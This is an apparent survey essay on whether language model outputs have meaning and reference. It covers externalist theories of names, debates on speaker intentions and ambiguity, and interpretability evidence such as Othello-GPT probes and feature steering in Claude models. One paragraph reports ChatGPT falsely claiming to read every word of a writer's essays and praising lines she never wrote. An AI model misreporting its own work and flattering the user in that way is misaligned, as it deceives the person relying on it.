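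Evans wanted to explain how names can change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and used the name for the island. He didn't intend to change its reference, so Kripke's account seems to imply that we are still talking about the mainland. On Evans's account, "Madagascar" now refers to the island, because nearly everything people associate with the name comes from there.

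Koch explains that Evans's account differs from the old description theory because the information must come from the thing but need not be true of it. Evans took this information to consist of something like beliefs, so applying his account to a machine requires a substitute, such as whatever the system has stored in connection with the name.

The account suits a language model better than it suits Luke. A model is trained on thousands of sentences about Peano, most of which exist because of things Peano did, so a few mistakes won't affect what the name refers to. Luke has only one piece of information, and it arguably comes from Gödel's proof. On this account, his "Peano" might refer to Gödel, though nearly everyone thinks it doesn't.

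### Why "water" doesn't mean oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes two objections to Mandelkern and Linzen. The first is that Kripke never thought a causal history was enough for a name to refer. When Kripke described how a name passes from one person to the next, he wrote about intentions and avoided causal language, so an account that leaves out intentions can't rely on his authority. Ostertag accepts that models might have the right intentions, or that Kripke might have been wrong to require them, but either claim needs its own argument.

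His second objection is that history doesn't explain reference even for people. To explain why "water" refers to H₂O, we have to explain why it doesn't refer to something else instead. History explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, which never played any part in our use of the word, but it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people have used "water" around H₂O, they have also used it around oxygen.

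Relying on experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists are also in the presence of oxygen whenever they are in the presence of water. Even if chemists strictly apply "water" only to pure samples of H₂O, and the rest of us defer to this strict use, they also use the word in other ways. They ask for glasses of ordinary drinking water like everyone else, and their use in the laboratory varies with their purpose. Normal water will do for a warm water bath, but the exact mix of isotopes matters in some experiments. Ostertag doubts that an account that mentions only history can explain how we defer to the right uses.

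This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain all reference by history alone, but less serious for the claim that models *inherit* reference. Something must make "water" refer to H₂O and not oxygen when people use it, perhaps what they had in mind when they introduced the word. Someone who borrows the word doesn't have to settle this again. Luke can pick up "water" without having any view about oxygen, and Mandelkern and Linzen describe the training text as having a history of *referential* use. But this reply makes human intentions part of the history, and it doesn't answer Ostertag's first objection, because the borrower still needs to be connected to that history in the right way.

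### Taking part in a language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks many philosophers are wrong to judge language models by theories of how mental states get their content. He thinks a model's inner states mostly don't qualify under those theories, but that its words can still have meaning, because there are separate theories of how words get their meanings. Language depends on a system that already exists, and one can use that system without having created any of it.

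He illustrates this with Evans's later work, which describes the use of a name as a practice with two kinds of participant. Producers deal with the thing itself. They can recognise it and add new information about it. Consumers store information that circulates under the name and use the name on that basis. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we refer to Aristotle perfectly well. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have plainly stored the relevant information, since they can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand on their answers. (Evans himself thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement.)

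On this view the sceptics are partly right, because models depend on people who have dealt with the world more directly. But the view may slightly understate what current systems can do, since a model that can recognise a building in new photographs and describe the damage to its roof is doing some of what Evans's producers do.

Grindrod's other illustration comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of words by what they are for. People keep using a word or a type of sentence because it benefits both speakers and hearers. Sentences that state something, for instance, stay in use because they often give hearers true beliefs, which they do by corresponding to states of affairs, somewhat as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular use of a sentence belongs to this history if the sentence's function helps to explain why someone or something reproduced it. No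 particular mental state has to accompany that use.

This lets Grindrod distinguish the ants from a language model. The function of the word "Peano" plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, whose shape is a coincidence. It does help to explain a language model's output, because the model has learned when and why people produce the word from an enormous record of its use. Grindrod doesn't think the same is true of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it, because he thinks it captures too little of what explains how people use words. But the program and a language model seem to differ only in degree, and he doesn't say how much a system has to capture before its words mean something.

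Emma Borg has a similar view. Grindrod cites her earlier argument that speakers' intentions may have been needed to set up a language's conventions but not each time someone follows them. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg argued in 2025 that models' outputs have the standard meanings of their words because the models defer to the linguistic community, even though they lack the original intentionality that agency and conscious understanding require. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human speech gets meaning both from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and from the language itself, whereas a model's output gets it only from the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all such views because they think even deferring to other people requires an intention.

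### Meaningful words without belief

If any of these accounts of borrowing is right, a chatbot that says "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has produced a false sentence about two real places, not just a string that looks like one. That is more than Bender and Koller allow. But externalists get this result by showing how little a speaker needs in order to refer, so we can't learn much about the speaker from it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. The man in the Chinese room could hand out symbols that refer to hamburgers, because his rulebook follows the usage of Chinese speakers, and he would understand the symbols no better than before.

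Koch's argument doesn't show that models have mental states, since he assumes from the start that they have none. The history of the word "Peano" also doesn't show that any state inside a model is about Peano. To establish that, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to what training selects a model's inner states to do. Luke's text and a chatbot's output can both be false for the same reason, but Luke has also made a mistake about Peano, because he believed what he wrote.

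## Ambiguous words, new names and the speaker's intentions

The name "Peano" is easy to borrow because nearly everyone who uses it is talking about the same man. "Bat" has two histories, one leading back to flying mammals and the other to sports equipment, and someone who borrows the word must borrow one of its two meanings. When the borrower is a person, the speaker's intention seems to determine which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye build on this to argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, that language models lack those intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning at all.

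### What Sita said about the bat

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she is talking about that, and on their reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that it is false, because Sita meant the animal. If so, her intention counts for more than her listeners' shared interpretation in determining whether the sentence is true.

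They allow one kind of exception, which they think is rare. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her "bat" means whatever the first speaker's did.

Other words raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" probably means that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see that far, it could easily mean that Sita was wearing them. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. In each case the words have more than one possible reading, and which one is meant depends on the speaker's intention.

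Even if that is right about people, it doesn't follow that a model's sentences are meaningless. Without a speaker's intention to settle which is meant, "A bat is stuck in the window" would still have two possible meanings. If nothing is stuck there, the sentence is false on both. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" hardly has a second meaning to rule out.

### Which language is it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and any set of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions settle what they mean in an actual language, but something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain, so what Sita says depends on which variety of English she intends to speak. But she can't say it to Canadians in Toronto and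 mean the car, because she has no reason to think they will understand. Every word, including "Canberra", needs an attitude of this kind to attach it to a set of conventions. Without one, they argue, the marks on the screen belong no more to English than to any other possible language.

But only one of those languages helps explain why the marks are there. A model writes "boot" where it does because of how English speakers have used the word, and languages that nobody has spoken had no influence on it. Stone and Stojnić (2026) develop a view of this kind in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They agree that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, but deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, even when people are speaking.

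Stone and Stojnić's evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant has said something false about rats, and loses the point, without intending to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić argue that the word is "rats" because an automatic process selected that entry from the contestant's mental vocabulary, and the entry gets its meaning from its history among English speakers.

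Their account also explains Sita's mistake. She selected the entry for the animal, so her sentence was about the animal, whatever her listeners thought. An account based on intentions also gives the right result for Sita but has more difficulty explaining the quiz. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant still intended to speak English, and that this intention gave "rats" its meaning. Slips can't rule out this reply, because the people who make them are always trying to speak some language. But slips do show that a person can use a word with its usual meaning without intending to use that word.

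Stone and Stojnić argue less convincingly that rules of discourse settle what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what two people did to him. They argue that such rules are too rigid to be mere clues to what a speaker has in mind. People who hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to think the speaker used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, although the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. That is good evidence that grammar can override a speaker's intention. But something still has to determine whether the sentence about Liz describes a reaction or makes a comparison, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

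### Intentions a child could have

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes for a speaker to mean something, and the speaker may be unable to put these attitudes into words. If meaning something required a deliberate resolution to follow the conventions of English, small children would mean nothing by what they say. Sita understands both senses of "bat" because she has a concept for each. When she believes that an animal is stuck in the window, her belief contains the animal concept. If that belief leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck there, without also needing a thought about communication.

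This is a sensible account of ordinary speech, but it makes their second premise harder to defend. On this account, an implicit intention is an inner state that represents something and explains what the speaker says. Whether a language model has such states depends on what happens inside it.

### One vector for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the mammal or the sports equipment, so nothing in the model could settle which is meant. They make a similar argument about names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. If most of the training text that uses the name is about a famous boxer, they suggest, the name might refer to the boxer even when a chatbot is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

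A language model starts with the same vector for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the baseball bat. After a few layers of attention, "bat" has a different vector following a paragraph about caves than following one about baseball. Stone and Stojnić explain that training produces this difference because the model has to predict what comes next. It has to assign higher probability to words like "serve" and "fault" after one use of "racket", and to "din" and "banging" after another, so training pushes the vectors for the two uses apart.

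*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) measures this in three models with between 117 million and 32 billion weights. The researchers put an ambiguous word in two sentences that made its sense clear, and compared its vectors layer by layer using cosine distance. For vectors u and v this is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In all three models the distance rose through the early and middle layers and then partly fell again, even though the models' predictions for the two sentences went on diverging. Anyone who compared only the final vectors would therefore underestimate how well the models separated the senses. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), the researchers also intervened on the models, by transferring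 activations from one run to another and by disabling layers, and found that the distinction affected the output.

So the single-vector argument fails, but two details limit what these experiments show about intentions. First, attention in these models can't use later words. If a text begins "A bat is stuck in the window", the vector for "bat" can't reflect anything after it, although the vectors for later words can. Second, the experiments tested how models process a word that is already in the text. When a model writes "bat", that word has no vector yet, so the model produces it from the last vector before it. An intention to talk about the animal would have to be in that earlier vector.

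Suppose researchers found a state in the model that, after a question about flying mammals, makes "bat" likely and then steers the text towards wings rather than innings. That state would do much of what Sita's animal concept does, since it would differ between the two senses and help explain the choice of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that the state isn't *about* bats, since vectors, like words, can be interpreted in many ways.

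That objection may be right, but it is a general doubt about whether any state of a model has content, and it applies just as much to words with only one sense. If words can inherit their meanings from earlier speakers, ambiguity is a fairly small problem. "Bat" already has two meanings in English, and a model's inner state only has to link a given use of the word to one of them.

### Word fragments and chance

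Hattiangadi and Schoubye also support their second premise by pointing to how text is split into tokens. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often, so the resulting pieces needn't be units of meaning. "Jackson", for instance, might become "Ja", "ck" and "son". They conclude that the model has lost even the information about which parts of the text are words.

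The model loses that information at the start, but it can work much of it out again from the surrounding tokens. People do something similar with speech, which mostly has no gaps between words. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to infer where the words begin and end. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a transformer can't detect whether its vectors encode language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. That is a good point about the transformer design, which researchers use for all of these, but it applies much less to a particular trained network, whose weights come from one kind of data.

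Their point about chance is better. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and any sentence she might choose would convey that. A model's candidates for the next token don't have this in common. The model gives each token a score z, and the software makes its probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the only candidates are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the score for "Canberra" is 3 higher. At a temperature of 0.75, "Canberra" is about 55 times as likely, and the answer will be "Sydney" roughly 2 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, it will be "Sydney" about 18 percent of the time. The same model in the same state can therefore give either answer, so it is hard to maintain that it intended all along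 to give the one that came up.

The randomness in choosing tokens is a reason to doubt that a specific intention produces every sentence, but it can't show that the sentences are meaningless. At a temperature close to zero, the software almost always takes the top-scoring token, which removes the randomness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye wouldn't say that its sentences then become meaningful. Chance also plays no direct part in their original problem. The word "bat" appears only once in the list the software draws from, so the draw can't determine whether it means the animal or the sports equipment.

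### Reading as if someone had written it

People learn a lot from chatbots' answers, which is odd if those answers are meaningless. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. They think the user in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and the most likely to be informative. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. On this view, the user doesn't learn about bats by being told about them, as they would from a zoologist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people learn from chatbots instead.

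The pretence explains why users interpret the answer as they do, but not why that interpretation is useful. If ants happened to leave a trail that spelled "The bridge is out", you would learn nothing about the bridge by pretending that somebody had written it. A chatbot's answers are more useful because they depend, through the training text, on what bats and bridges are like.

That dependence needn't amount to linguistic meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes a hypothetical species of frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like the word "rain". An English speaker could use the croak to predict the weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can consistently say that chatbots are informative even though their words are meaningless. But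 unlike a model's output, the croak and the ants' trail resemble English only by coincidence.

An account of ersatz meaning also has to explain a chatbot's failures. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, then praised lines she had never written. As with the Sydney reply, Stone and Stojnić argue that since these statements are false, they must mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that they are false only within the pretence, but then the pretence has to do nearly everything that people normally expect meaning to do.

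### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald explore a position between these two. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have said and found out. Lederman and Mahowald's version, which they call "bibliotechnism", adds the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words could still mean something, just as the words in a library's books do even though the library has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

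When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in a printed copy of the biography. The word would also refer to him on a photocopy made by accident when a page blew into a faulty machine. Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of the biographer's word *basic* and that of the copies *derivative*.

Models write new sentences as well as copying old ones, so the library view needs to explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple machine that takes sentences people have written and swaps the names at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it means something even if nobody has written it before. Its name comes from one text and its structure from another. A program that picked every word at random would be different, because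 even if it once produced a sensible sentence, nothing in the process would have made the words fit together. They think language models are more like the name-swapping machine, since whether a model produces intelligible text depends on whether it was trained on intelligible text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but different meanings. If the statistics of its text were also the same, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But the imaginary community would understand both the training text and the outputs, so the example changes only what the text means, not whether it is intelligible. A photocopier would also make identical copies in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept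 that photocopies have meaning.

### A chimney called Blim

New names are harder to explain on the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be about Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so there was no earlier use of the name to copy.

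In their second case, the thing itself is new. A model draws something with keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses those names to describe the drawing. They didn't report trying this, but expected models to be able to do it. Suppose the model draws a house, calls the chimney "Blim" and the door "Oska", and writes that Blim is to the left of Oska. Nobody could have referred to that chimney before, because it didn't exist.

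If "Blim" has only derivative reference, some person's intentions must be behind it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **Raters**, whose feedback shapes the model. But they expect that models without this training could do the task nearly as well.
- **Builders**, who might intend whatever the model writes to have its normal meaning, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of yet. But another team might build an identical model only to calculate how probable sentences are, and it would be strange if that model's words didn't refer and the chatbot's did.
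- **Users**, who ask for the names. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the names would still refer.
- **Readers**, who make sense of the result. But readers can also get information from the frog, whose croak isn't a word.

The reply about users is the weakest of these. Someone who already doubts that models can refer has no reason to agree about the random prompt, and in normal use a person does ask for the names and then accepts them.

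Lederman and Mahowald prefer a simpler explanation, at least for interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The usual theory is that people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If the model intends to use "Blim" for the chimney, this theory also applies to the model. They regard this as some evidence that models have intentions, but emphasise that intentions in this sense don't require consciousness.

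A model's use of a new name is weak evidence against the library view, because that view has another reply. The training text contains many examples of people introducing names, such as "let *x* be the shorter side" or "we shall call this valley Eden". If a new sentence can get its meaning from old words and an old structure, a new name might get its reference from an old way of introducing names, together with old words such as "chimney". This reply works well if the model writes "I'll call the chimney Blim", but less well if it only prints "Blim" beside the chimney, since there are then no words linking the name to the chimney.

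Stone and Stojnić also doubt that intentions determine what new names refer to. Suppose a friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. Stone and Stojnić think Ted is still the rooster, because of what the words mean. This is plausible. Now suppose a friend describes Marion Starlight just as GPT-4 did, but was thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, and had misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre. That is harder to accept, since Luke's false belief about Peano didn't mean that his text was about Gödel.

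### Having an object in mind

Pepp's work suggests a less demanding alternative, on which naming something new requires only being able to have an object in mind. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two ideas that Frege and Russell held together. The first is that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it. The second is that thinking of something requires a way of working out which thing it is. One can accept the first and reject the second. If someone sees a rock in the fog, takes it for a man and says "He isn't moving", there is a good case that she has the rock in mind, because it prompted her words, even though she couldn't have identified it correctly.

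*The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt, 2025) places Pepp in a group of philosophers, influenced by Keith Donnellan, who reject Kripke's view that a name refers by tracing back to its introduction. For them, a new name isn't a special problem, because what matters is whether the speaker has something in mind when using it.

The drawing is a favourable case for a language model. A model is linked to Robespierre only indirectly, through what people have written about him, but it produced the characters that make up the chimney, and they are still in its input. In Evans's terms, the model would be a producer of the name "Blim" and not just a consumer. To have the chimney in mind, however, the model would also need an internal state that stands for the chimney, guides what the model writes about Blim, and sometimes misrepresents the chimney. Researchers could look for such a state as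 Titus proposes, by altering it and seeing whether the model then put Blim on the other side of Oska.

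## Othello-GPT and representation inside a network

Before researchers can alter a model's state for the chimney, they have to find that state and say what makes it represent the chimney. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

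### Probe, erase, correct

A model that continues "The man with the children" with "is" may be representing the subject as singular.

To test for information, researchers train a probe. It receives only the model's activations, not the sentence, and has to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and training sets w and b, and it predicts "plural" if the result is positive. If its predictions hold up on new sentences, the activations carry the information. Harding measures how much they carry as

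I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. If half of all subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit. On average, a probe's loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits.

The model might still not use the information, just as a tree doesn't use the information in its growth rings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, which interventions sometimes solve. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers erase it by changing the activations so that good probes can no longer tell singular from plural. They then check the probabilities the model gives to different verb forms. If it gave "is" 99 percent and "are" 1 percent before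 the change, and gives each 50 percent afterward, it was using the information. If it instead gives "was" 99 percent afterward, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

Such damage is hard to avoid because the same activations carry information about many things. An edit meant to remove information about grammatical number might also scramble information about sentence structure, and the model could get the verb wrong for that reason. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that the edit barely changes their predictions, though nobody can check every property.

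Researchers test whether a model's mistake comes from a misrepresentation by correcting its internal state. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Researchers push its activations towards the pattern that goes with plural subjects. If the model then prefers "are", it had probably misrepresented the subject as singular.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but not the one on error. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring reliable success at a particular task, so inaccuracy doesn't by itself explain failure. Many maps of underground railways distort distances and still work very well. But without the possibility of error, nothing makes the frog's state about flies rather than flies-or-bees. Harding's test doesn't establish where the standard of correctness comes from,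 because it starts from a task the researcher stipulates.

### Twenty million games of Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the disc positions in a game of Othello, though the input never describes those positions.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Because a single move can flip discs in several directions, knowing who placed a disc doesn't tell you its current colour.

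Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3". The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and the researchers didn't give it the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. It learned to predict the next move, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. This network's top prediction was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

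They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes, with two layers, were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. If the two-layer probes had been computing the position themselves from traces of the moves in the activations, they should have done well on the untrained network too.

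To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned what to do in those positions by remembering games that reached them.

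### Mine, yours and empty

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated, non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear form. They used linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 62 percent for guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

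The earlier linear probes failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the activations corresponds to black. Predicting legal moves doesn't require one, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

Editing the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations:

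x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing a disc left 0.02.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think the linear result answers the worry that an observer may be able to work out the board from Othello-GPT's activations without the network itself representing it. An expert could similarly work out where the jet streams are from the state of a climate model that has no variable for them, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. The linear result makes it unlikely that the probes computed the board state themselves. However, a network could use information in a form that people find hard to read, so the interventions are better evidence of representation than the linearity of the encoding.

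The finding holds across different networks, including small ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer.

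### Many local rules

A transformer can't keep track of an Othello game the way people do, by updating the last position after each move. The network computes the position after move 20 in its later layers, and the early layers that process move 21 can't read from those. Nanda and colleagues found that the network does encode which discs each move flips, but applying those changes one after another would take up to 60 layers, and the network has eight.

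Othello-GPT seems to rely on a large collection of local rules. In 2024 researchers traced one of these to a neuron that responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Other neurons detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. There are also "clock neurons", which respond to how many moves have been played. These are useful because moves at the edge of the board are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact method, but they doubted it.

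Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it correctly represents all 64 squares. They suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board representation still changed its predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network was still using it.

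Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends on what the term requires. The network's use of local rules is evidence against one if the term requires a general grasp of how discs trap one another. But if it requires only an inner state that tracks the position and guides the choice of moves, the network has one for most of the game, even though it works out the position using many local rules.

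### A board or only moves?

The list of moves determines the board position, so any state that carries information about the position also carries information about the list. Information alone therefore can't settle which of the two the state is about.

Li compared the network to a crow that listens to two friends calling out their moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves itself, and the friends find that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. It is natural to say that the seeds stand for the friends' physical board. But Othello-GPT learned from games that a program generated, with no physical board involved, so its states represent at most an abstract position, like the one described by a chess problem in a newspaper.

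There is still a good case that the network's internal states represent positions rather than lists of moves. Earlier moves affect which moves are legal only through the position and whose turn it is, so two games that reach the same position with the same player to move have the same legal continuations. The experiment with impossible positions is stronger evidence, because no legal list of moves leads to those positions. The edited state therefore can't represent such a list, but the network's predictions still fit the board. A sceptic could redescribe the state of each square as some complicated feature of the list, but the only apparent reason to group those features together is that they describe a board.

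Some philosophers would add that the network's states are related to one another as the squares are. On structural accounts of representation, a set of inner states can represent a set of things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Nicholas Shea developed such an account in 2018, alongside one based on information. The standard example of structural representation is a rat's place cells, neurons that each respond to a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected, and in some models of route planning the rat uses these connections to find a short way to its goal.

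Mirroring a structure is too common to be sufficient for representing it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with the frog's success at anything. Following Shea, Williams holds that a system must also exploit the correspondence. Its processing has to be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and its success has to depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

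By this standard, the spatial evidence from Othello-GPT is weak. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions found by the linear probes, those for neighbouring squares lay close together and roughly formed a grid. But they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid even with an untrained network. The rule about A4 also suggests that the network doesn't use it much, since a system that used the board's layout could apply one rule everywhere. The case for representation in Othello-GPT therefore rests mainly on information and use.

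A language model's activations might correspond to the world only because they correspond to text. For example, a model represents the names of similar colours with similar activations, but Williams notes that it might be exploiting only how people use the names. Williams finds better evidence that a model exploits a correspondence with the world in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on capital cities. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland, it added a certain vector to its activations. The researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The method had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the results suggest that the model's processing is sensitive to the relation between a country's vector and its capital's.

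Success is harder to define. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would still be the best prediction of what people write, but it would be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital. Applying Williams's account requires knowing whether the model's task was to predict what people write or to answer correctly, and Williams tries to settle this by looking at how developers trained the model.

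### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers don't know in advance what to probe for in a large language model, so they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a very large set. They then look at which texts activate each feature. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model produced the reply "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

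(Sparse autoencoders don't always find features that the model really uses. Some of what they find may be a statistical artefact, so tests that change the model's behaviour are important here too.)

In 2025 Anthropic used related methods to trace how features affect one another as a model answers a question. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" likely. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, so this is good evidence that the model used an intermediate state that carries information, and did not rely only on having learned that "Austin" tends to follow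 words like these. The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated at the same time.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that results like these show understanding, which they take to be grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which brings together "the orange bridge in San Francisco", the same description in other languages, and a photograph of the bridge.

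*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts in a way that reflects the facts. This understanding is fixed in a model that links its feature for Michael Jordan with basketball, but it changes in Othello-GPT, which has to recompute the position after every move. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network trained on games between expert players uses more of the board. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state contributed to a prediction. Almost all of the contribution came from the squares that made the move legal when the network was trained on random games, but distant squares also contributed when it was trained on expert games.

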